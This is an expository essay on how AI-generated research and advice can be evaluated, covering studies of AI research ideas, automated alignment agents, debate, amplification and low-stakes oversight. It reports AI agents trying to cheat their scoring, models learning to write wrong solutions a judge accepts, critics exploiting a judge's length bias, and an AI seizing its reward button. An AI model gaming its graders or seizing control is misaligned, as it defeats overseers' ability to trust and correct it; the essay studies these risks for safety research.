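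Even a clear result would be weak evidence of how good the AI is at choosing proteins. If the trial fails, the cause could be the protein, the molecule, the dose or the choice of patients. The trial also tests only one drug. If 10 percent of ordinary drug candidates won approval and 15 percent of the AI's did, detecting that difference would take about 680 drugs of each kind, by the formula used for the Kenyan trial.

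### The same ideas on paper and after 100 hours of work

Ideas for experiments on language models are much quicker to test, so researchers can compare what experts thought of an idea with how it turned out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this with 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Expert reviewers had scored all of them as written proposals in an earlier study.

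Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method itself. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

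| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The scores of the AI's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas also ended with lower scores than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that reversal could be due to chance. It is significant on most measures only if the 181 reviews are treated as independent, and they aren't, because four or five reviews cover the same project.

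Reviewers who saw only the proposal mostly assumed that the method would work. One said that one AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that there might be no paper if they didn't. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

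Reviewers gave some proposals credit for work that was never carried out. One AI idea included a study in which native speakers and cultural experts would rate the model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project replaced these raters with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer marked the project down for it. The same thing happened to six of the AI's ideas and none of the human ones. Leaving those six out doesn't change the main result, so unrealistic plans explain only a little of the fall in scores.

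The scores ideas received on paper were also only weakly correlated with their scores after they were carried out, on most measures. Among the AI's ideas, those that had seemed most exciting on paper tended to end up less exciting than the rest. An overseer who rewarded exciting proposals would therefore have trained the AI to propose ideas that turned out less exciting.

The later scores are still opinions from people who spent less than an hour on each review, and such scores can't show whether anyone will use these ideas in five years. The researchers also spent 20 percent longer on the human ideas, although reviewers rated the code equally good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so current models' ideas may hold up better when carried out.

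Judging research ideas by carrying them out is expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour, a $600 bonus for finishing and $50 for each review, or about $2,900 per idea before computing costs. Turtel and colleagues trained their forecasting model on 20,480 scored forecasts. Carrying out that many ideas at the same rate would cost nearly $60 million.

### Cheaper signs of a good idea

Si and colleagues suggest training a model to estimate how well an idea would work and using its estimates as the reward. Developers could build such a reward from several easily obtained signals, but each can favour the wrong ideas.

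One way to judge a research plan is to mark it against a rubric drawn from a published paper. A language model reads the paper and lists what a good plan for answering the same question should include, such as a control group or a certain comparison. Another model then marks new plans against the list. The rubric contains some hindsight, because the paper was written after the experiment had shown what it needed. But it favours plans that resemble the paper's, and a plan that reaches the answer by a shorter route may miss half the items. The rubric also can't include warnings about failed approaches that nobody wrote up. If one item is checking results with human experts, a plan can earn the point by promising a study that nobody will pay for, as six of the AI's ideas did.

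A model used to grade research plans has its own biases. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI-written reviews of papers focused more on technical validity and less on novelty than expert reviews did. Training a model to score well with such a grader would probably produce plans that are technically careful but unoriginal.

Citations reflect what other researchers did with a finished paper, so they are closer to a real outcome, but they take years to build up. *TastyBench* shortens the wait by using citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. It found that models close to the frontier were quite bad at predicting, from summaries, which of two papers had the higher rate. *TastyBench* suggests that the measure itself may be flawed. Papers on fashionable subjects get cited quickly, as do papers by famous laboratories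 and papers that other researchers are refuting. An AI rewarded for citations could do well by proposing whatever the field is already excited about.

A model can also learn to predict which of two methods will perform better, using papers that report results for both. Si and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025) as an example of learning from known results. This is like training on past public events, except that published papers usually report a new method beating an old one. The predictor may therefore learn to recognise the method that the paper introduced, which would not help it choose between two new ideas.

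Even an unbiased predictor will overestimate the ideas it ranks highest. Suppose the true quality of ideas and the predictor's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. If a developer takes the top-scoring idea out of 100, its predicted quality will be about 3.5 standard deviations above average and its true quality about 1.8, which is still very good. But if the developer uses the predictions as a reward, training will push the model toward ideas the predictor overestimates as strongly as toward good ones.

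When experiments are short, a developer can run them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI wrote the code for all of them. A model that reached an expert's score with half as much computing on its experiments counted as twice as good. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got a multiplier of 2.3 against the best human attempt at each problem, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

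A current model can outdo experts at choosing the next experiment when results come back within days. But TasteVal supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can decide which problems are worth the effort, which is part of a researcher's skill. The estimated rate of progress also depends heavily on the measure used. Frontier models' ability has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by the computing multiplier, but about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up, when measured by final scores on the same tasks.

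### Automated researchers with a score to raise

Only some problems in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, give quick results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner picked ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. They gave each one to a team of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

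The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model gave honest answers 60 percent of the time before training and 80 percent afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100 percent. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results across those tests. A method that closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0, so the agents had to improve on every test to score above 0.

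Chen and colleagues hid one more test from the agents. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on that test. The methods they selected for further checks worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and nearly always improved behaviour in conversations where another AI tried to provoke the failure.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on the failure in question, to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, which could try roughly 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans submitted an idea and never saw a result. But being able to test and select methods this way is also the advantage of having a score. When new runs started from the researchers' ideas,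 the agents did no better than when they chose their own direction.

The agents were good at improving what the tests measured, but there are signs that the tests missed some damage. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell with the final method for each of the ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

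A monitor also found that agents had tried to cheat in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a better score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, the agent copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the detected attempts produced a final method, but the monitor may have missed others.

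Novelty did not reliably predict quality here. In two extra runs, the agents could use only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough. The winning methods did at least as well as the others on the main score. In the provoked conversations, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse.

### Experts' preferences as the answer key

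Much safety research has no metric to improve. For example, a proposal might aim to predict how a future AI would attack the people monitoring it, but no such AI exists to test the prediction on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether a model can tell a good proposal from a bad one, treating safety researchers' preferences as the correct answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched those of researchers outside the pair 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68 percent for judgments in which the researcher was strongly confident.

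Baig and colleagues kept the pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77 percent of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. Most others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

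Part of the problem seems to be that models give a proposal credit for answering its assigned question. Fable 5 judged 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions correctly. Its total of 60 percent implies that it judged only a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question correctly. The instructions had warned against judging proposals by how well they fit the question, but models still improved by 17 points on those pairs when Baig and colleagues removed the question. A developer who used such a model to supply rewards would be training for relevance, which is easy to see but has little to do with whether the research is worth doing.

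A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal by the reader's estimate, including the discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web.

A more basic limit is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the 77 percent measures how often researchers agree with each other, and the 60 percent measures how often a model agrees with them. Si and colleagues found that experts overrated AI-written ideas before they were carried out, and every proposal in TASTE is AI-written. If the researchers made the same mistake, a model with better judgment would lose points for disagreeing with them. The low scores show that current models can't stand in for these researchers, but not whether the models or the researchers would pick better research.

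Baig and colleagues used human judgment because they saw no alternative for the hardest tasks. These particular proposals all describe experiments, so an alternative is to carry them out. At the cost of Si and colleagues' study, carrying out 135 of them would take about $390,000, not counting computing. Some would probably cost much more.

### Which research anyone can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), explains why these results look so different by asking how people evaluate each kind of work. He sorts research into three groups:

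- "Number-go-up" research has a clear measure, and the question is whether it improved. The ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied belong here.
- In "normal science", such as biology, people have to ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was informative. They have a good record of settling them, because they can run more experiments or check the mathematics.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, people can only think and argue. Disagreements there last for generations.

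Work counts as conceptual research if it can't be tested at the time someone has to judge it. Einstein's theory of relativity took enormous conceptual skill, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because other physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. By the same reasoning, an overseer choosing between two TASTE proposals today is judging conceptual research, even though either proposal would become normal science once someone ran the experiments.

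Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the alignment research that people can test. This research resembles biology, and experiments on AI models run faster than experiments on mice. He worries about the rest, which includes judging untested safety plans and deciding whether the evidence adds up to a case that a system is safe. He proposes automating the testable research first and using it to find better ways of judging research that can't be tested.

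One of those ways is to ask how far to trust the AI that did the work, as people trust a textbook because of its authors' reputation. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation. It looks at who produced the work and how, unlike process supervision. Suppose people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and see whether it does well on level 2. If it does, they have some reason to trust it on level 3.

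A reader replied that this test can't separate an AI that has learned to do good research from one that has learned to do research that looks good to people. Both would pass on levels 1 and 2, where people can tell the difference. Carlsmith had noted that an AI could defeat the method by deliberately misleading its testers, but the AI in the reader's example could defeat it just by learning what its graders reward, without intending to mislead anyone.

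Another reader doubted that normal science is as easy to check as Carlsmith suggests. The reader had found two repeatable measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemicals, one about ten times the other. The reader thought one group had measured something slightly different from what it intended, and that more experiments would not reveal this to anyone who hadn't thought of it. Carlsmith answered that once somebody suggests the explanation, an experiment can test it.

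The reader accepted that people can usually verify a flaw once an AI points it out, but nobody can verify an AI's claim that a paper has no flaws. This seems right, and it matters most for safety, where people want to rely on the claim that nothing is missing.

### Waiting for the work to fail

Carlsmith also takes some comfort in judging AI output being a problem for every industry. Companies want AI to design products and plan strategies, so they will spend heavily on better ways to judge such work, and safety researchers can borrow them. A company can eventually check whether a strategy made money, but he notes that such results are scarce and slow to come.

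Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He thinks most work needs no special skill to evaluate, because people can wait to see whether it fails. If a company hires a bad head of marketing, customers stop coming. If an AI cheats on a programming task, the program doesn't work, and someone notices. In his view, the hard cases are things like bridges, where failure comes late and is disastrous.

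In his example, an owner hands an AI $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if she can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. She then waits another year before pressing it, while lawyers and accountants look for anything illegal or underhand. She never has to judge the AI's business plan, and needs only enough knowledge to hire competent people.

Carlsmith's point about scarce results seems to count against this, since no developer could train an AI on thousands of billion-dollar companies. Byrnes replied that people reached the Moon without practising on earlier Moon landings. An AI with general ability and a desire for the reward could work out a long plan for itself.

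That is a fair answer for an AI that already has the ability. The example shows how an owner could get useful work out of such an AI, but doesn't explain how the AI learned to plan. One possibility Carlsmith considers is that developers train AIs on tasks with clear scores until their skills carry over to everything else. He thinks this might take much more powerful systems, which would also be more dangerous. The year of checking could also teach the AI to hide its frauds better, which is the danger Cotra saw in late rewards.

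Byrnes wasn't recommending the button, which he expects to produce good science and huge profits "right up until catastrophe", because an AI that wants the reward may eventually find it easier to seize control of the button than to earn the reward. Summarizing Byrnes's view, Carlsmith drew the implication for safety research that nobody can give an AI a low reward for taking over after it has taken over.

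Carlsmith argues that a developer can try again when a flawed idea for making AI more capable leads to a failed training run, but might get no second attempt if the argument that an AI is safe is flawed. A reader added that research on making AI more capable can always fall back on an objective measure, such as revenue, while alignment depends on human judgment that may be faulty. The reader concluded that capability research may simply be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible, and said it was one reason to slow the development of more capable systems.

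Waiting is still useful for many parts of safety research. If a method for reducing sycophancy doesn't work, users will complain, as they did to OpenAI. The exception is judgments whose failure would be both late and irreversible. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that AIs doing safety research could get such judgments wrong without intending sabotage. Where human judgment is consistently flawed, the research will contain consistent errors that nobody detects. The AIs could then produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous system is safe, and its developer could release the system in good faith.

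## Debate and amplification: what they assume about the future

An overseer who can't wait for results and can't judge a proposal well on her own can ask AIs for help. Researchers have proposed three main ways to organise that help: iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate. All three are meant to produce a better judgment today than a person could make unaided.

In iterated amplification, which Christiano developed, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of an AI model answer those, and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, and copies of the improved model help the person in the next round. If M₀ is the first model:

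M₁ learns to imitate a person helped by copies of M₀

M₂ learns to imitate a person helped by copies of M₁

and so on. If the person asks five sub-questions each time, M₃ learns to imitate an answer that combines 155 smaller ones (5 + 25 + 125), although nobody ever works through all of them. Mistakes carry over too, since M₂ learns from people who relied on M₁.

Recursive reward modelling builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed that agents trained this way help the user rate the next agent. For instance, a user rating a flood barrier design might have one assistant check the engineering and another check the budget. The method assumes that, for many tasks, people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Leike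 and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, because a bare answer gives the user nothing to evaluate, and suggest that the user ask for an explanation as well.

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. Each AI can attack the weakest-looking part of its opponent's case, then the weakest-looking part of the defence, until the dispute comes down to something the judge can settle. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument is four levels deep, it has 10,000 claims at the bottom, but a debate follows one path and ends at one of them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises the theory that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could correctly answer any question in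 PSPACE, a class that includes finding the winner of some very complicated games.

These methods fit Christiano's idea that a developer can treat good reasoning about the distant future as a short-term task. He calls it "basically a dead end" to rely on rewarding a model for very long-term predictions, for the reasons in his example of a 40-year horizon. But finding the relevant tide records, spotting a gap in an argument or revising a probability after a new survey takes minutes or hours, and a person with AI help can judge the work the same day. An AI trained on many such tasks might then reason well about the year 2080 without any reward for what happens in 2080. Ought's case for supervising steps is similar. The idea depends on people being able to recognise good reasoning about the distant future.

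### Which flood barrier to build

Suppose a coastal city must choose between a fixed wall along its waterfront and movable gates across the harbour mouth. The wall costs $2 billion and the gates cost $3 billion. Either should last 50 years, and any flood that gets past them will do $10 billion of damage. The wall is as safe as the gates if the sea rises slowly, but storms will overtop it more often if the sea rises fast.

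| | Slow rise | Fast rise |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a flood with the wall | 0.2 percent | 1 percent |
| Yearly chance of a flood with the gates | 0.2 percent | 0.2 percent |
| Cost of the wall plus expected damage | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| Cost of the gates plus expected damage | $4 billion | $4 billion |

If p is the chance of a fast rise, the wall's expected total cost is 3 + 4p billion dollars. This equals the gates' $4 billion when p is 0.25, so the city should build the gates if p is higher.

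One AI argues for the gates and another for the wall. The second AI objects that the gates will go over budget, and the first points to the builder's fixed-price bid, which the judge can read. The second then objects that gates jam. The judge can also read operators' records of how often similar gates failed to close, but those records don't show whether this city will still be paying for maintenance in 2070. Finally, the two AIs debate how fast the sea will rise. They agree about the tide records and about what the published models of melting ice predict, but one puts the chance of a fast rise at 15 percent and the other at 35 percent.

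| Claim at the end of the debate | Can the judge check it today? |
|---|---|
| The builder has offered a fixed price of $3 billion | Yes, in the bid |
| Similar gates failed to close in 2 of 1,000 storms | Yes, in the operators' records |
| The sea at the harbour has risen 20 centimetres since 1950 | Yes, in the tide records |
| The city will probably maintain the gates for 50 years | No |
| A fast rise has at least a 25 percent chance | No |

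The judge can check the evidence for the last two claims, but she still has to turn it into a probability. Even in 50 years, the city will have little evidence about which AI gave the better number, because a slow rise is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower forecast (0.85) as under the higher one (0.65).

### What the AI can foresee

Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all assume that today's evidence and arguments are enough to rank the options by their expected consequences. In the city's case, the evidence and arguments have to be enough to show whether the chance of a fast rise is above or below 25 percent.

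Defenders of these methods reply that oversight only has to capture what the AI can foresee. Christiano took this position in 2021. Because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years, he asks only that an AI's decisions be as good, given what anyone could expect at the time, as those of an equally capable AI that is trying to help. If no AI can tell how fast the ice will melt, a city that builds the wall and then sees the sea rise fast has been unlucky. Oversight fails if the AI expects a fast rise and recommends the wall anyway.

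This seems to be the right standard, and courts hold trustees to much the same one. It also makes the overseer's job easier, because she needs to know only as much about 2080 as the AI does. But an AI can meet this standard and still give bad advice. Two debaters that learned from the same papers may share a mistake about ice sheets, and then neither will point it out to the judge. The standard also requires the AI to convey what it knows to the judge.

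### Knowledge that an AI can't explain

Christiano calls this problem informed oversight. He imagines an action that works for reasons that are very hard to discover. An AI might learn from a great deal of data that the action tends to turn out well, but, as with the particle accelerator, an overseer who approves only what she understands would reject it. Amplification may eventually help her find the reason, but by then the AI may be able to find actions that work for even more obscure reasons.

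For example, an AI trained on records from thousands of harbours might predict that silt will block the city's gates. When the judge asks why, it can point only to a faint pattern across 300 measurements. The other debater learned from the same records, so it may make the same prediction and be no better at explaining it.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, first asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't refuse such actions. Christiano again pointed to the competition.

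Dai also asked why the overseer couldn't approve the action on the grounds that it had worked before, even if she didn't know why it worked. He guessed that the AI's advantage was memory, since it had learned from all its training data while she started afresh with each case, and he suggested giving her the data. Christiano agreed that she could study it, but saw no guarantee that her methods would find everything the AI had learned from it.

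Dai then suggested that she ask how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it herself, since people's own ideas also have effects they didn't foresee. Christiano thought the cases were different, because someone who works out a sophisticated plan usually understands why it works.

An overseer who approves whatever has worked before can end up approving actions that only appeared to work. In Dai's example, someone who defends a computer network has an imperfect detector of attacks. She tries several defences, and one happens to make the detector miss an attack. She then uses that defence more because it seems to have worked. Christiano accepted that this can happen even to an overseer who never looks at the results of the action she is rating, as under MONA, because her expectations come from past results. He also thought reasoning from past results was too useful to give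 up.

A good track record can sometimes replace an explanation. If the AI predicts silting at 500 harbours and surveys a year later show that it was right about 450 of them, the judge has good reason to trust its unexplained prediction about the city's gates. No AI has a record like that for 50-year predictions, so the judge has the least reason to trust unexplained predictions when they are long-term.

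### Theories that end with a human answer

Debate also assumes that the judge can check the final claim. A dishonest debater can try to prevent this by making its false claim hard to find. The researcher Beth Barnes named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of obfuscated arguments with prime numbers. Suppose a debater says that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that a factor exists, but neither can find it in a reasonable time. The honest debater therefore knows that one of the claims is false but can't show the judge which one.

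Their solution gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into sub-claims, and the estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose probability it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the last round a human judges whether the remaining claim is true, and the prover earns

reward = direction × (answer − probability)

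Here the direction is +1 if the prover challenges the probability as too low and −1 if it challenges it as too high, and the answer is 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose the estimator gave 0.3 and the prover challenged that as too low. The prover gains 0.7 if the judge finds the claim true and loses 0.3 if she finds it false. If such claims are true 30 percent of the time, the prover's average reward is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0, so on average it gains nothing by challenging an accurate probability.

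The estimator therefore doesn't have to identify which sub-claim is false. If one of ten is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 10 percent chance of being false, and the prover can't gain much reward from any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can keep a dishonest prover's reward low on average without using vastly more computing power than the prover.

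An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable. This means that if each sub-claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fairly small number. The researchers corrected their main theorem in July 2026 after some of them found a mistake in the original definition of stability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler set of rules for the same kind of problem. Suppose an AI says that two thirds of the papers on a subject support its claim, when in fact most of them don't. It must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. An opponent who checks one of the supposedly supporting papers at random has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error, so ρ is 4. If the AI says that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single error could change the result, and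 the opponent might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, the opponent wins if it can show that the argument is this fragile.

With three levels of argument and a ρ of 4, an honest opponent catches a lie at least once in 64 debates on average, so about 190 debates give the opponent a 95 percent chance of catching it. With 99 sub-claims at each level, checking everything would mean checking almost a million claims. The new rules also make honesty the best strategy on each question, while the older ones guarantee this only on average. Li and colleagues proved that no rules can do much better without assuming more about how human judgment works.

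These results help less with arguments about the future. If the gates will work only if ten separate things all go right, ρ is 10, and debate saves no work over checking each one. A recommendation to build the gates based on a 26 percent chance of a fast rise would also be fragile, because it would flip if the true figure were 24 percent. Both sets of rules reject fragile arguments, including correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejection the safe choice. It usually is when an AI is asking permission to do something, but a city that rejects the arguments for both barriers is left without protection from the sea.

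A bigger difficulty is that the theory treats the final human answer as correct by definition. A judge can answer yes or no when asked whether a fast rise has at least a 25 percent chance, but her answer is an opinion, so an estimator trained on such answers would learn to predict what judges believe about the sea. The guarantee for honest provers also requires an AI that can answer every sub-claim correctly, and no AI can do that for the sea level in 2080. An AI might be able to do it for claims about what today's evidence supports, which is all Christiano's standard requires, but the judge would still need some way to check those claims.

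### Experiments with known answers

Researchers have tested debate mostly on questions whose answers they knew. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The researchers had the answers but used them only to measure accuracy. In the debate version, the same Gemini model also argued against each solution as a critic. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

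Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent, then fell as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed close to that for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. The critic's main benefit is that accuracy lasts longer, not that it peaks two points higher, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

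The critic could exploit the judge too. When critics could write as much as they liked, they won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. Limiting them to 150 words solved this, but could also stop a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles that a computer could mark. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Adding a critic made no difference in the other two. Critics helped when they were better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what they said instead of summarising it. This explanation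 is tentative because the study tested only five pairs. If it is right, debate may not help much with forecasts of the sea level in 2080, because the judge cannot check a critic's claims about it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share who chose the true statement from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while talking to a single AI that argued for one side didn't help. Each person chose between two statements, so guessing would score 50 percent. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which would be too few to show that 57.6 percent is better than guessing. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent and seemed to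 lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that drop could be due to chance.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) reports larger benefits for claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate raised accuracy by up to 15.2 points among people with mainstream beliefs, but by 4.7 points among sceptics who started out wrong. An overseer with a firm but mistaken view of the future may be just as hard to persuade.

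The style of an argument also affects human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Adding jargon, padding, fallacies or a misleading first impression to one side's speeches moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points on average. The researchers kept only speeches that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training also selects for whatever sways the judge, over many more attempts.

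Two other experiments used AI judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), judges did better on a set of factual questions as their general ability rose, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* found that a limited ability to check claims can make a judge less accurate. Its debates were about invented countries. One question was whether losing access to a supply of tin had weakened a country, which resembles a real policy question, except that the experimenter had decided the answer in advance.

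None of these experiments scored a judge against later events. The closest work is on AI forecasters that share their views. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had three models review each other's forecasts and then revise their own, and scored them on 202 resolved Metaculus questions. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes InfoDelphi, a system for forecasters that start with different evidence. But the models in both papers cooperate, and no judge chooses between them, so even very accurate forecasts wouldn't show that a judge can recognise the better side in a debate.

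Researchers could fairly easily test whether debate helps when neither the debaters nor the judge knows the answer. They could have two AIs argue over questions that will resolve within three months, then compare the judge's probabilities before and after each debate with what happened. Questions that have already resolved would give faster results, if the researchers could keep the answers from leaking. The test wouldn't cover 50-year forecasts.

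### When mistakes are cheap

The remaining assumption is that a single mistake does little harm, so developers can correct it afterwards. In 2021 Christiano defined a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions, and only its average behaviour over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than developers take to collect new data and retrain the AI.

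Under this condition, an AI that does badly on a new kind of question does limited harm before retraining improves it. Christiano's goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an AI that is trying to help, within

loss ≤ c × D × k × √T

D is the most that one decision can matter, k is how many decisions pass before the AI can learn from one, T is the total number of decisions, and c is a constant. The limit on total loss grows with √T, so the limit on average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. With 100 times as many decisions, it is a tenth as high. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simple learning problems. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but has no proof.

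*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer could use debate to argue that an AI is safe. It relies on the low-stakes condition and assumes that the debates avoid obfuscated arguments.

A chatbot that suggests recipes easily meets the condition, but a city that builds one barrier every 50 years doesn't, because a single decision can cost it billions and it makes too few decisions to average over.

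Small decisions can also fail the condition if the overseer is mistaken. Retraining corrects an AI that does something she would reject. But if she underestimates the chance of a fast rise in sea level, new debates will repeat her error until the sea rises faster than she expected. If 100 towns a year choose a barrier this way and the error takes 50 years to show, they will have made 5,000 choices before anyone learns of it, even if no single choice matters much to the world.

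Christiano doesn't think low stakes guarantee safety. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in thousands of small steps. If people can't understand the steps, things can still get steadily worse. In an interview with Daniel Filan, he compared people in such a future to a rich person who keeps giving subordinates instructions but can't find out what is happening.

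People can sometimes make a decision depend less on a disputed forecast. Suppose the builder can put the wall on wider foundations for an extra $0.3 billion, so that the city can raise it for $1 billion if the sea starts to rise fast. If raising the wall in time keeps the yearly chance of a flood at 0.2 percent, the expected total cost is 3.3 + p billion dollars, where p is the chance of a fast rise. That is lower than the total for the gates if p is below 70 percent, and lower than the total for the plain wall if p is above 10 percent. The debaters' forecasts of 15 and 35 percent are both in that range, so the judge no longer has to decide which is right. The city has this option only because the sea rises slowly enough to leave time for building.
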